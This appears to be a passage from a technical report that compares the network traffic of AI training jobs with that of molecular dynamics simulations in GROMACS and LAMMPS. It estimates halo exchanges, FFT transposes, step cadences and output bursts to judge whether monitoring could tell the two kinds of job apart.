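A training job can also have a faster rhythm within each iteration. In NVIDIA's H100 run, each copy of the layers outside the experts was split across 16 GPUs, giving 64 copies. Each copy had to process 128 of the 8,192 sequences in 23 seconds, one per micro-batch, or between five and six micro-batches per second. Each micro-batch had its own pipeline messages and all-to-alls. *Forced Oscillations* likewise mentions 5 to 30 fluctuations per second within the high-power part of an iteration. An observer with fine enough data would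 find both periods and could mistake the shorter one for the length of an iteration.

Neither rhythm is perfectly regular. In ordinary synchronous training, every iteration waits for the slowest GPU, so a fault in one part slows the whole job. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) therefore models a cadence that varies between iterations and drifts over time. The video model's iteration time fell from 10.5 to 9.5 seconds after engineers removed a machine with a failed network card and fixed other network problems. Its input videos also varied in length, so GPUs with short videos had to wait for those with long ones. Jia and colleagues ran a 15-billion-parameter model on 16 GPUs with and without a machine they knew was slow. With that machine, the main all-gather reached only a quarter to a third of its normal bandwidth.

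Even without a fault, a training job can spend much of each iteration waiting for data. Li and colleagues obtained a partner company's traffic records for five production models trained on 384 to 1,664 GPUs. Communication took up to 20% of the iteration time for one model and up to 55% for another. If such a job moves to a faster network, or shares its current one with different jobs, the timing of its traffic can change even though the program stays the same.

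## Biomolecular simulation with GROMACS

Molecular dynamics simulates how atoms move. A researcher supplies the starting positions of the atoms in a system, such as a protein and the water around it. The program calculates the force on every atom, moves each atom a tiny distance and repeats. Biologists use it to study how proteins fold and how drugs bind to them. According to *Accelerating Molecular Dynamics Simulations using Fast Ewald Summation with Prolates* (Liang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), molecular dynamics uses more than 20% of the computing time on the world's 500 largest supercomputers, so anyone monitoring a scientific cluster would often see its traffic.

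GROMACS, which began at the University of Groningen in the early 1990s, is one of the most widely used programs for biomolecular simulation. A large GROMACS job can complete thousands of simulation steps in the time one AI training iteration takes.

### One time step

A step usually advances the simulation by only 2 femtoseconds (2×10^-15 seconds), because chemical bonds vibrate too fast for much longer steps to follow. The processes of interest often take microseconds or milliseconds, so Liang and colleagues estimate that a typical simulation needs 10^9 to 10^12 steps. Each step starts from the positions that the previous one produced, so the steps cannot run in parallel. To finish sooner, the researcher has to compute each step faster, usually by dividing the same atoms among more GPUs, which is called strong scaling. As the computing time per step falls, network delays take up a larger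 share of it.

In each step, the program first calculates the forces between atoms. Forces from chemical bonds each involve only a few atoms. Van der Waals forces act between all pairs of atoms, but they weaken so quickly with distance that the program can ignore pairs beyond a cutoff of about 1 nanometre (nm). At a density of 100 atoms per cubic nanometre, an atom has about 420 others within that distance. For a million atoms, the cutoff reduces the number of pairs from 500 billion to about 200 million. Forces between electric charges reach much further and require a second method, particle-mesh Ewald, which has its own network traffic. The program then adds up the forces on each atom and uses Newton's laws to update its velocity and position.

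Finding the pairs also takes time, so GROMACS keeps a list of nearby atoms and updates it only at intervals. The list includes atoms slightly beyond the cutoff because atoms move between updates.

### Domain decomposition and the halo exchange

GROMACS uses domain decomposition, which divides the simulated box into cells and assigns each cell to a rank that updates the atoms inside it. Atoms near the edge of a cell interact with atoms in neighboring cells, so the ranks send each other the positions of these atoms and the resulting forces in a halo exchange.

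GROMACS's *Parallelization*, a chapter of the program's manual, describes the eighth-shell method, which reduces communication by having each rank receive atoms only from the cells on one side of it in each direction, instead of from all 26 surrounding cells. CHARMM's *Domain Decomposition*, the documentation of another program that uses the method, specifies a region one cutoff deep on the positive x, y and z sides. Only one rank calculates the force between two atoms in different cells. Because the forces on the two atoms are equal and opposite, this rank can send the result back to the rank that owns the other atom. Each step therefore has two halo exchanges, one to send coordinates before the force calculation and one to return forces after it.

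With this method, a rank needs atoms from seven neighbouring cells. Three share a face with its own cell, three share only an edge, and one shares only a corner. GROMACS delivers these atoms with three messages by forwarding data from rank to rank. In the first phase, every rank sends boundary atoms to its neighbour in the z direction. In the y phase, it sends its own boundary atoms plus any it has just received that the next rank also needs. The x phase works the same way, and the atoms from the corner cell pass through two intermediate ranks in total. The forces return in the opposite order, x, y and z, and the ranks along the way add up the contributions to each atom.

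A phase consists of one or more pulses, each of which moves data one cell further. If the cells are thinner than the cutoff, a second pulse must fetch atoms from the cell beyond the nearest one. GPUs need large cells to stay busy, so one pulse per direction is nearly always enough. With one pulse per direction and a three-dimensional division, each rank sends six messages per step, three with coordinates to neighbours and three with forces to the neighbours on the opposite sides.

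The communication software affects how closely these messages follow one another. In the version based on MPI, the standard message-passing library, the CPU manages every transfer between GPUs. It waits for the GPU to gather the boundary atoms, sends the message, and waits again before the next pulse can use the received data. NVIDIA's *A Practical Guide to GPU-Initiated Communication for Molecular Dynamics at Scale* counts 12 such waits in a step with six pulses. Each launch of a program or memory copy on the GPU adds another 2 to 10 microseconds.

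*Redesigning GROMACS Halo Exchange* (Doijade, Alekseenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that removes these waits by letting the GPU send the messages itself. It processes all pulses together. A rank gathers its own boundary atoms immediately and waits only for those it must forward. Over InfiniBand, each pulse still leaves as one message, so the redesign mainly changes the timing of the messages.

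### How fast the steps repeat

Doijade and colleagues compared the two versions on Eos, an NVIDIA supercomputer with 4,608 H100 GPUs and 400-gigabit-per-second InfiniBand. They simulated mixtures of water and ethanol with between 45,000 and 46 million atoms. In multi-node runs, they used four of the eight GPUs in each node because scientific clusters more often have four per node.

Speed is reported in nanoseconds of simulated time per day. Dividing this by the simulated length of a step gives the number of steps per day. The table lists the wall-clock time per step and the cadence for the faster version, assuming 2-femtosecond steps, which fits the reported timings.

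| Atoms | GPUs | Atoms per GPU | ns/day with MPI | ns/day with GPU-initiated messages | Time per step | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45,000 | 4 | 11,250 | 1,126 | 1,649 | 105 microseconds | 9,500 |
| 180,000 | 8 | 22,500 | 973 | 1,249 | 138 microseconds | 7,200 |
| 720,000 | 32 | 22,500 | 944 | 1,103 | 157 microseconds | 6,400 |
| 23 million | 1,152 | 20,000 | 633 | 716 | 241 microseconds | 4,100 |

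The first two jobs ran inside a single node, so their halo exchange never reached the scale-out network. The 720,000-atom job used eight nodes and the largest used 288. The three smaller jobs took between 100 and 200 microseconds per step, the range that Doijade and colleagues give for the peak speed of GROMACS on several GPUs.

In GROMACS measurements, strong scaling peaked near 20,000 atoms per GPU. With fewer than about 10,000 to 25,000 atoms per GPU, there isn't enough arithmetic to occupy the more than 100 processors on an H100. In timings taken inside the GPU with 11,250 atoms, computing the forces between atoms in a rank's own cell took 22 microseconds. The halo exchange and the force calculations that depended on it took at least 80 microseconds, and other tasks took another 30 to 40. With 90,000 atoms per GPU and the box divided in only one direction, the local force calculation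 took about 150 microseconds, as did the halo exchange with its dependent forces. The program could therefore run the two at the same time and hide almost all of the communication.

Adding GPUs therefore soon stops speeding up the simulation of a small system. For example, a simulation of 5.8 million atoms on 512 GPUs ran at only 15% of the speed that perfect scaling would have given. The MPI version, with its slower messages, reached only 11%, so faster messages helped, but they didn't increase the amount of arithmetic for each GPU to do. At 20,000 atoms per GPU, a system of a million atoms can use about 50 GPUs efficiently. Only much larger systems, such as the billions of atoms that researchers simulate with LAMMPS, can occupy many thousands.

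Most studies of biological molecules simulate tens or hundreds of thousands of atoms, although systems with millions are becoming more common. Researchers who have more GPUs than one simulation can use often run an ensemble, which is a set of simulations with, for example, different starting conditions. In an ensemble of independent runs, the GPUs communicate in many small groups with little or no traffic between them, even if the scheduler lists the ensemble as one large job.

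The Eos measurements leave out the traffic from long-range electrostatics. Doijade and colleagues used a reaction-field model, which replaces distant charges with a uniform medium, to isolate the short-range forces and the halo exchange. Their runs therefore contain no Fourier transforms, and a biological simulation that needs them could take much longer per step. Their halo exchange also did not yet work with particle-mesh Ewald divided among several GPUs.

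### Halo traffic at 20,000 atoms per GPU

The number of bytes in a halo exchange depends on the shape of the cell. This calculation assumes cubic cells, 100 atoms per cubic nanometre and a halo 1.2 nm deep, which leaves some room for the neighbour list beyond a 1 nm cutoff. The density is realistic. *Breaking Down the Parallel Performance of GROMACS, a High-Performance Molecular Dynamics Software* (Andersson, Murugan and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulation of a protein in water with 35,000 atoms in a cube 7 nm wide, or 102 per cubic nanometre.

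A cell with 20,000 atoms has a volume of 200 cubic nanometres and an edge *L* of 5.85 nm. The halo of depth *r* covers three sides of it, so its volume is

(L + r)³ − L³ = 7.05³ − 5.85³ ≈ 150 cubic nanometres

The halo holds about 15,000 atoms, three quarters as many as the cell. NVIDIA's code sends three 4-byte numbers per atom, or 12 bytes, so the coordinates take 180 kB and the returning forces another 180 kB. Because of forwarding, the three messages in each exchange differ in size, at about 49 kB in the z phase, 59 kB in the y phase and 72 kB in the x phase.

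Each GPU therefore sends 360 kB per step and receives the same amount. The 23-million-atom run takes 241 microseconds per step, so each GPU sends 1.5 GB/s on average. With steps of 100 to 200 microseconds, the average would be 1.8 to 3.6 GB/s. A 25 GB/s link could carry the 360 kB in 14 microseconds, so it would be busy for only 6% of a 241-microsecond step.

Latency still makes the exchange slow. If every message has a fixed delay of 4 microseconds and the phases run one after another, each exchange spends 12 microseconds on delay and 7 on transfer. The two exchanges would take 38 microseconds per step. Doubling the bandwidth would save only 7 microseconds, while halving the delay would save 12.

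Some of this traffic stays inside the node. If four GPUs in a node hold a two-by-two block of cells, half the messages in two of the directions travel over NVLink. Roughly two thirds of the bytes leave the node, about 4 GB/s for all four GPUs together, compared with the 36 GB/s calculated for the Llama 8B training job on Alps. On racks where NVLink joins all the GPUs, the halo exchange can avoid the scale-out network entirely. Doijade and colleagues simulated 720,000 atoms on 32 GPUs of such a system.

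A port counter read once a second would average over about 4,100 steps of the largest job and show a steady load. An observer would need more than 8,000 readings per second to detect the cadence of the steps. A packet capture could show the separate messages.

### Why electric charges need a grid

Distant charges cannot simply be ignored, because the force between two charges falls with the square of their distance, while the number of atoms at a given distance grows with the square of that distance. GROMACS also usually treats the box as if copies of it filled space in every direction, so that the molecules have no artificial outer surface. Each charge then interacts with every other charge and with all the copies. According to GROMACS's *Long Range Electrostatics*, the sum of these interactions converges very slowly if they are added one by one.

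A method from before the computer age, Ewald summation, splits the interaction into two parts. For charges at distance *r*,

1/r = erfc(βr)/r + erf(βr)/r

The function erf rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the distance grows, erfc is 1 minus erf, and *β* sets how quickly they change. The first part fades quickly with distance, so the program can calculate it together with the other short-range forces. In an example from the GROMACS manual, it falls to a hundred-thousandth of the full interaction at a cutoff of 0.9 nm. The second part extends across the box but varies smoothly, so the program can represent it as a sum of waves. The amount of computation needed to evaluate this sum directly grows with the square of the number of atoms, or slightly more slowly with a better algorithm.

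*Particle mesh Ewald* (1993) introduced a cheaper way to calculate the smooth part. Its cost grows only slightly faster than the number of atoms, because it uses the fast Fourier transform (FFT), an efficient method for converting values on a grid into waves. The calculation, usually called PME, has five parts:

1. The program spreads each charge over nearby grid points, typically a block of 4 × 4 × 4.
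2. A three-dimensional FFT turns the grid of charges into waves.
3. The program multiplies each wave by a known factor, which converts charge into electric potential.
4. An inverse FFT turns the waves back into values on the grid.
5. The program interpolates from the grid to find the force on each atom.

PME communication differs from a halo exchange because each wave extends through the whole box. The wave's amplitude depends on the charge at every grid point, so every rank that holds part of the grid must contribute to calculating it.

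### Transposes, slabs and pencils

A three-dimensional FFT consists of one-dimensional FFTs along every line of the grid, first in one direction, then the second, then the third. A rank can transform a line only if it holds the whole line. No matter how the ranks divide the grid, some lines initially span several ranks, so the ranks must redistribute the data between the transforms. This redistribution, called a transpose, is an all-to-all like the one that turned the rows of a small table into columns.

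In a slab decomposition, each of *P* ranks holds a stack of complete layers from a grid with *n* points along each edge. It can transform the two directions within the layers straight away. Before the third direction, it cuts its slab into *P* blocks, keeps one and sends the others to the other ranks. In single precision, the data take about 4 bytes per grid point, so each pair of ranks exchanges

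4n³/P² bytes in each direction

Each rank needs at least one layer of the grid, so a grid of *n* layers can be split across at most *n* ranks. *CROFT* (2020) identifies this limit as a reason many FFT libraries scale poorly.

A pencil decomposition divides the grid in two directions, leaving each rank with a long column that is complete in the third. It needs two transposes instead of one, but each involves only a row or column of ranks. If the ranks form a square arrangement, each group has √*P* members, and a pair within it exchanges

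4n³/(P√P) bytes in each direction

Pencils can use up to *n*² ranks. They send more data in total, but in fewer and larger messages.

The next table applies both formulas to two hypothetical jobs. A quarter of the GPUs handle the PME grid, and the others hold 20,000 atoms each, at the same density as before. The grid spacing is 0.10 to 0.11 nm, slightly finer than the 0.12 nm default that a developer gives in the GROMACS forum thread *Fourierspacing*. The totals include the forward and inverse FFTs.

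| | 64 GPUs, 960,000 atoms | 1,024 GPUs, 15.4 million atoms |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs for PME | 16 | 256 |
| Grid | 192 × 192 × 192 | 512 × 512 × 512 |
| Slabs: bytes per pair in a transpose | 111 kB | 8.2 kB |
| Slabs: messages sent per PME GPU and step | 30 | 510 |
| Slabs: data sent per PME GPU and step | 3.3 MB | 4.2 MB |
| Pencils: bytes per pair in a transpose | 442 kB | 131 kB |
| Pencils: messages sent per PME GPU and step | 12 | 60 |
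| Pencils: data sent per PME GPU and step | 5.3 MB | 7.9 MB |

A PME GPU would therefore send 9 to 22 times the 360 kB that another GPU sends in the halo exchange. These transfers are still small compared with those in AI training, where one expert-parallel all-to-all can involve hundreds of megabytes per GPU. With slabs, the messages in the larger job are also so small that latency would limit them. Each slab would be only two layers thick, while a single charge spreads over four, so pencils would be more practical.

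Charges near the edge of a slab or pencil also land on grid points that belong to the next rank, so neighbouring PME ranks have to combine the overlapping parts of their grids. PDC, the supercomputing centre at KTH in Stockholm, helped develop a version of PME for GPUs that combines these overlaps instead of first moving the atoms' data to the rank that owns the grid points. This adds communication similar to a halo exchange to the all-to-all. With slabs in the smaller job, three overlapping layers would be about 440 kB.

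### Ranks reserved for PME

An all-to-all among all ranks would soon dominate a large job, so GROMACS can reserve some ranks for PME while the others calculate the short-range forces. The manual recommends three ordinary ranks for each PME rank in a rectangular box and two in a rhombic dodecahedron. Using a quarter of the ranks for PME cuts the number of messages by a factor of about 16. With slabs, a transpose among 1,024 GPUs would need more than a million messages, while one among 256 GPUs would need 65,280.

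The ordinary ranks must send their atoms' coordinates to the PME ranks and receive forces in return. With 20,000 atoms, this takes 240 kB each way, more than the 180 kB of the halo exchange. If each node has one PME GPU that serves the other three, most of this data can travel over NVLink, but the transposes then run entirely between nodes. On the scale-out network, many ports would exchange small amounts with a few neighbours, while one port per node would exchange larger amounts with other nodes.

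If the 1,024-GPU job completed one step per millisecond, each node would send about 0.7 GB/s of halo data over the scale-out network, plus 4.2 GB/s for the transposes with slabs or 7.9 GB/s with pencils. PME would produce most of the traffic, even though only a quarter of the GPUs work on it.

### How well PME scales

Measurements on older CPU-based machines show that PME can limit the speed of a whole simulation. Andersson and colleagues simulated a coronavirus spike protein bound to a human receptor, a system of 850,000 atoms, on up to 2,048 cores. Up to 256 cores, the short-range forces limited the speed. Beyond that, the ordinary ranks waited for PME. When PME ran at its fastest, the 3D FFT took half of the PME time, and most of that was communication. Their smaller system, with 35,000 atoms, ran slower on 512 cores than on 256, and at 512 cores it spent more than 90% of its time on MPI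 communication.

GPUs shorten the calculations, so communication takes a larger share of the run time. Until 2023, GROMACS could use only one GPU for PME in each simulation, which kept most jobs to a few nodes. It then added support for cuFFTMp, an NVIDIA library that distributes an FFT over many GPUs and nodes. NVIDIA tested the new version on a cluster of A100s, using one GPU per node for PME and three for the rest of the calculation. A simulation of the virus STMV, with about a million atoms, scaled well to eight nodes, where dividing PME among GPUs made it 1.6 times as fast. It ran only slightly faster on sixteen nodes, where there were about 17,000 atoms per GPU, close to the limit that Doijade and colleagues later found without PME.

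The larger benchPEP-h system, with 12.4 million atoms, scaled up to 64 nodes (256 GPUs), the most that NVIDIA tried. There it ran 11 times as fast as with a single PME GPU. Each GPU still had about 48,000 atoms, so the test did not reach the scaling limit.

Other users may not get such gains. In another GROMACS forum thread, *Performance optimization with PME GPU decomposition*, a user simulating about three million atoms got 38 ns/day on one node with four GPUs and only 39 ns/day on two nodes. Adding more nodes slowed the simulation. The user's logs suggested that the PME ranks could not keep up with the other ranks.

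FFT tests outside GROMACS suggest that the network is the main obstacle to scaling. NVIDIA transformed a grid with 2,048 points along each edge in 78 milliseconds on eight A100s and 4 milliseconds on 2,048 of them, a 20-fold speed-up from 256 times as many GPUs. If each grid point holds an 8-byte complex number, one transpose moves 69 GB, or 268 MB per node. Each node could send 100 GB/s, so the transfer alone would take about 2.7 of the 4 milliseconds.

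NVIDIA's *How to Scale Fast Fourier Transforms to Exascale* reports newer tests on H100s and on GB200 racks with NVLink between nodes. On H100s, the FFT slowed down when it spread from one node to two and had to use InfiniBand. For a grid with 1,024 points along each edge, 64 GPUs in one GB200 rack were faster than 1,024 H100s. On the GB200 system, benchPEP-h reached almost 200 ns/day, nearly twice its speed on H100s with InfiniBand. At 2 femtoseconds per step, this is nearly 1,200 steps per second, far fewer than the 4,100 of the larger system without PME.

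### Hardware and software can change the pattern

All-to-all traffic does not reliably identify GROMACS on every machine. According to *GROMACS on AMD GPU-Based HPC Platforms* (2024), AMD's GPUs had no FFT library that scaled as well as cuFFTMp for small grids, so GROMACS could spread PME over several nodes only for very large systems. A job that keeps its FFT within one node sends no FFT transposes over the scale-out network.

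Using fewer grid points can also shrink the transposes. Liang and colleagues replaced the functions that split the electric interaction with others that reach the same accuracy on a coarser grid. In a simulation of a million atoms of protein and water on 960 CPU cores, their method used nearly 14 times fewer grid points and ran about 2.5 times as fast. In the smaller example in the table, the same reduction would lower the data that a PME GPU sends per step from 3.3 MB to about 0.24 MB, which is less than another GPU sends in the halo exchange.

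GROMACS can also avoid the FFT. The 2026 release notes, *New and improved features*, describe an interface to external libraries that use the fast multipole method, which groups distant charges and calculates the combined effect of each group. Simulations of the same molecules could therefore produce different traffic patterns, and a detector trained to expect the FFT's transposes would need new examples.

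### Slower cycles

A simulation also includes operations that don't run at every step. In the runs on Eos, the CPU updated the neighbour list and reassigned atoms to cells every 200 steps. GROMACS keeps the same selection of boundary atoms between updates, so halo message sizes stay fixed for 200 steps and then change slightly. GROMACS also periodically sums quantities such as energy across the ranks, which requires a global reduction.

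The table converts these cycles into real time for the run with 23 million atoms, in which each step takes 241 microseconds. Only the first interval comes from Doijade and colleagues. The others are plausible settings, which a researcher can change.

| Event | Interval | Time between events | Data involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour search and reassignment of atoms | 200 steps | 48 milliseconds | Atoms that have moved to another cell |
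| Global reduction of energies | 100 steps (assumed) | 24 milliseconds | A few numbers |
| Trajectory output | 50,000 steps (assumed) | 12 seconds | 276 MB of positions |
| Checkpoint | 15 minutes (assumed) | 15 minutes, or 3.7 million steps | 553 MB of positions and velocities |

Trajectory output records the atoms' positions for later analysis, and a checkpoint lets the program resume after a failure. At the assumed setting, the program writes trajectory output every 12 seconds, which is within the range of training iteration times. An observer whose instruments sample slowly might notice this cycle and miss the 50,000 steps between outputs.

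The burst would still differ in size from a gradient all-reduce. If one rank collects all the positions before writing them, its port receives an extra 276 MB every 12 seconds. In a one-second reading, this adds about 18% to the 1.5 GB that the port receives from the halo exchange. The other ports each send only 240 kB more, too little to notice. In training, by contrast, the gradient exchange raises traffic on all the job's nodes at about the same time. On clusters with a separate storage network, writing the simulation's positions to disk would not add to the traffic on these ports.

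## Large atomistic simulation with LAMMPS

Materials scientists often need to simulate far more atoms than biologists do. A magnetic pattern in a crystal or a crack in a metal can be a micrometre wide, and a cube of copper that wide contains about 85 billion atoms. LAMMPS, which dates from 1995 and was developed largely at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, is one of the most widely used programs for such work. Like GROMACS, it calculates forces and moves atoms in steps. The largest LAMMPS jobs, however, use extra accelerators to hold more atoms, and a step can then take several seconds. Many AI training iterations take about as long, so an observer could not rely on the time between steps to distinguish these simulations from training.

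### Adding atoms instead of saving time

In weak scaling, the simulated piece of material grows with the number of GPUs, so each GPU always has the same number of atoms. The calculation on each GPU then takes the same time, and each GPU sends about the same amount of data, whether the job uses a hundred GPUs or ten thousand. Some delays still grow, such as those from congestion and from waiting for the slowest rank. Weak-scaling efficiency measures their combined effect. At 90% efficiency, a step takes 1.11 times as long as on a single node with the same number of atoms per node.

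LAMMPS jobs have no typical number of steps per second, because LAMMPS can also run smaller systems quickly. *LAMMPS-KOKKOS* (Johansson, Weinberg and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on up to 8,192 nodes of the American supercomputers Frontier and El Capitan. With two of the three force fields tested, LAMMPS completed about 1,000 steps per second regardless of the number of atoms, as long as it had enough nodes.

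### Swaps with six neighbours

LAMMPS divides the simulated box into bricks, one per rank. *Communication*, a chapter of the LAMMPS developer manual, explains that each rank also keeps copies of the atoms just outside its brick, called ghost atoms. The rank updates their positions in three stages, along x, then y, then z, and forwards atoms near edges and corners as GROMACS does. In each stage it swaps data with the neighbours on both sides, so it sends six messages in total. GROMACS sends only three because its halo covers one side of a cell in each direction, while the ghost atoms in LAMMPS surround the brick.

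The manual calls this forward communication. After the force calculation, reverse communication sends the forces on ghost atoms back to the ranks that own them, using another six messages in the opposite order.

LAMMPS's *Communication patterns* describes a setting in which both ranks calculate the force between two atoms on either side of a boundary, so neither has to send forces back. Johansson and colleagues found that this is typically the better choice on GPUs for simple forces between pairs of atoms. Other force fields need extra swaps. The embedded-atom method, common for metals, first calculates an intermediate value for each atom and shares it with neighbouring ranks before it can calculate the forces. A rank might therefore send six, twelve or more messages per step, nearly always to the same six partners. If LAMMPS uses bricks of unequal size to balance the work, a rank can have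 several partners on one side.

### What happens less often

Like GROMACS, LAMMPS lists pairs of atoms within the cutoff plus a margin, called the skin. It typically rebuilds the lists once any atom has moved half the skin distance, according to LAMMPS's *Neighbor lists*. Atoms that have left their brick then migrate to a new rank, and each rank selects new ghost atoms. As in GROMACS, message sizes change only at a rebuild.

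Computing totals such as energy and pressure requires a global reduction. According to LAMMPS's *How a timestep works*, output happens at the end of a step, and only on steps where the user has asked for it, perhaps every hundred or thousand steps. Other tasks can make global reductions more frequent. The ranks must combine their yes-or-no answers to check whether any atom has moved too far, and some methods of holding the temperature constant need the total kinetic energy in every step.

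ReaxFF, a force field for chemical reactions, is a stronger exception. It recalculates the atoms' charges at every step by solving two systems of equations iteratively. Each iteration needs data from neighbouring ranks as well as sums over all ranks. In Johansson and colleagues' tests, ReaxFF never exceeded 100 steps per second.

These reductions are much smaller than those in AI training. *Union* (Wang, Mubarak and colleagues, 2024) simulated a network shared by several programs, using stripped-down versions that reproduce each program's messages but replace its calculations with delays. The LAMMPS version ran on 2,048 ranks, used all-reduces with small messages, and exchanged point-to-point messages of 4 bytes to 135 kibibytes. The version of CosmoFlow, a neural network being trained on 1,024 ranks, performed a 28-mebibyte all-reduce every 129 milliseconds. Traces recorded from real programs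 would be better evidence than these models, and Shen and colleagues have released such traces for scientific and AI programs.

Snapshots can produce larger bursts. If a node holds 65 million atoms and writes three 8-byte coordinates for each, it sends about 1.6 GB to storage at the same time as every other node. Unless storage has its own network, port counters could show this as a regular burst across the whole job, much like a gradient exchange. Flow records would show that the data went to storage servers rather than other ranks.

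### Force fields learned from quantum mechanics

A force field is a formula for the energy of a group of atoms, from which the program derives the forces. Traditional formulas are fast but often inaccurate. Quantum-mechanical calculations are more accurate, but the computing time of common methods grows with the cube of the system's size. Researchers therefore run quantum calculations on many small groups of atoms and train a model to reproduce the results. Johansson and colleagues describe the move to these learned force fields as one of the main trends in LAMMPS.

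Many of them are neural networks. In each step, the network takes the positions of the atoms around atom *i* and returns an energy *E*ᵢ. The program adds these energies to a total *E*, and the force on atom *k* is

F_k = −∂E/∂r_k

where r_k is the atom's position. To find this derivative, the program goes through the network in reverse, as training does in its backward pass. Several force fields, including NequIP and MACE, run inside LAMMPS through PyTorch, a software library that AI developers also use for training. Someone who could observe only the chip would see a forward pass followed by a backward pass in both cases.

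Training and simulation produce different network traffic because they use derivatives for different purposes. Training needs gradients for the neural network's weights, and the ranks must combine them. In a simulation, the weights are fixed and each rank keeps an identical copy. Only the rank that owns an atom needs the derivative with respect to that atom's position. The ranks exchange the positions of ghost atoms and the forces on them, but not weight gradients.

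Training a force field does produce the gradient all-reduce. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) trained one on LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer, at 1.2×10^18 operations per second. Based on scaling tests, it attributes the only overhead added by using more nodes to the gradient all-reduce. An observer would be right to classify this job as AI training, even though its purpose is scientific.

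### Trillion-atom runs

LineShine also ran one of the largest atomistic simulations so far. *Extreme-Scale Atomistic Simulation of Real-Temperature Magnetic Skyrmion Dynamics by Coupled Spin-Lattice Modeling* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used LAMMPS with a small neural network to simulate 1.34 trillion atoms of iron germanide, each with a magnetic moment, or spin. The simulation used 12.45 million processor cores across 20,480 nodes and no GPUs.

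Razakh, Pennycook and colleagues (2025), in *Multiscale light-matter dynamics in quantum materials*, simulated 1.23 trillion atoms of lead titanate on 60,000 GPUs of the American supercomputer Aurora. They used their own program instead of LAMMPS. They report the time per step divided by the number of atoms and the number of weights in the neural network, so the time for a whole step depends on the size of that network.

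The table converts the reported speeds into seconds per step. It also includes a smaller GPU run with DPA4C, a family of force fields from *Universal Machine-learning Molecular Dynamics at the Speed of Empirical Potentials* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026).

| Run | Atoms | Hardware | Time per step | Weak-scaling efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 1.23 trillion | 60,000 GPUs | 2.3 seconds per thousand weights | 99.7% |
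| LineShine, large | 1.34 trillion | 20,480 CPU nodes | 24 seconds | 85.3% |
| LineShine, small | 168 billion | 20,480 CPU nodes | 3.0 seconds | 89.7% |
| DPA4C, largest network | 2.05 billion | 1,024 V100 GPUs | 2.3 seconds | 83 to 91% across five networks |
| DPA4C, smallest network | 2.05 billion | 1,024 V100 GPUs | 0.27 seconds | as above |

A step on Aurora would take nearly four minutes with a neural network of 100,000 weights. Razakh and colleagues cite an earlier trillion-atom run on an older machine that took 52 minutes per step.

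At such speeds, the largest simulations cannot cover much simulated time. With steps of 1 femtosecond, a nanosecond of the large LineShine simulation would take 282 days on the entire machine. Some published timings come from very short runs. When Chen and colleagues spread a fixed number of atoms over more nodes, the reported times correspond to only about five steps. A run this short could end before a monitoring system had collected enough data to find a cadence.

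The share of time spent on communication is harder to establish. LAMMPS logs list it separately, but published scaling results often give only an efficiency. The large LineShine run had an efficiency of 85.3%, so about 15% of each step, or 3.6 seconds, was time that a single node would not have needed. Chen and colleagues attribute this loss mainly to communication.

The volume of data is too small to explain a loss of that size. Each node held 65.5 million atoms, which at the crystal's density fill a cube 95 nm wide. A halo 1 nm deep around it contains about 4.2 million atoms. If each atom in the halo requires six 8-byte numbers sent out (position and spin) and six sent back (force and torque), the node sends about 0.4 GB per step, or 17 MB/s averaged over the step. Its network connection carries 200 GB/s, so the transfer takes about 2 milliseconds. The ranks probably spent most of the 3.6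 seconds waiting, for example for slower ranks to finish.

A smaller GPU test gives an upper limit on the share of time spent on communication. In weak-scaling runs with another compact force field, *Unlocking Multi-Component Bulk-Materials Molecular Dynamics with a Small-Footprint Machine Learning Interatomic Potential* (2026) found that evaluating the force field took 92% of the time on 4 GPUs and 80% on 144. The remaining 20% on 144 GPUs includes all communication and LAMMPS's other work, such as moving the atoms.

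### The halo of a two-billion-atom run

The DPA4C run provides enough detail to calculate its traffic. Each of the 1,024 GPUs held a cube of 2,000,376 atoms. That number equals 8 × 63³, which fits a diamond crystal of 63 unit cells along each edge, with eight atoms per cell. This calculation therefore assumes diamond, with 176 atoms per cubic nanometre and an edge *L* of 22.47 nm. The force field's cutoff is 0.6 nm. With an assumed skin of 0.2 nm, the halo is *r* = 0.8 nm deep, and its volume is

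(L + 2r)³ − L³ = 24.07³ − 22.47³ ≈ 2,600 cubic nanometres

Each GPU's ghost region contains about 460,000 atoms, 23% as many as the GPU owns. A position and a force each take three 8-byte numbers per atom, so each GPU sends 11 MB of positions and returns 11 MB of forces. The total is 22 MB per step, sent in twelve messages of 1.7 to 2.0 MB. In the example of training an 8-billion-parameter language model, each GPU sent 30 GB per iteration, more than a thousand times as much.

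With the smallest DPA4C network, the simulation completed 3.7 steps per second, so each GPU sent about 82 MB/s. The largest network has 49 times as many parameters and completed 0.43 steps per second. Its halo is the same size, because the number of ghost atoms depends on the cutoff and not on the parameters. Each GPU therefore sent the same amount of data per step but fewer steps' worth per second, which lowered the rate to 9.5 MB/s. In training, by contrast, a larger model has more gradients to exchange.

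Each node had 16 GPUs. If they hold a block of 2 × 2 × 4 cubes, about 42% of the data leaves the node. With the smallest network, that is 0.55 GB/s per node, compared with 36 GB/s for the language model. The simulation's rate is closer to the 0.36 GB/s calculated for training that synchronises only once every 100 iterations. A port counter read once a minute would not reliably distinguish those two jobs. More frequent readings would, because the simulation sends small messages several times per second, while the training job sends 30 GB every 84 seconds.

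Li, Xue and colleagues also ran a smaller system of 2,000,376 atoms on all 1,024 GPUs, which left fewer than 2,000 atoms on each. Parallel efficiency was at most 16%, and the fastest network completed about 430 steps per second, assuming 1-femtosecond steps. With cubic bricks, each GPU would have four times as many ghost atoms as atoms of its own. It would send only 0.38 MB per step, but at that speed it would send about 160 MB/s, twice the rate of the larger simulation.

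### Networks with a wider halo

DPA4C needs only a thin halo because its network processes each atom's surroundings once. Many of the more accurate force fields use message passing, which repeatedly updates each atom's description using those of its neighbours. After two rounds, an atom's energy depends on atoms up to two cutoffs away. The NequIP network in *Emergent Fatigue Dynamics from Foundational Interatomic Potentials* (2026) links atoms up to 0.45 nm apart, less than the 0.55 nm cutoff of the traditional copper force field in the same study, but two rounds are enough to extend its reach to 0.9 nm.

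A program can handle this by making the halo as deep as the full reach, but the halo soon holds more atoms than the brick. In diamond, 5,832 atoms fill a cube 3.2 nm wide. A halo 0.8 nm deep adds about 14,000 atoms, and one 2.4 nm deep adds 85,000. The GPU would have to run the network on many of these atoms, repeating work that other GPUs do.

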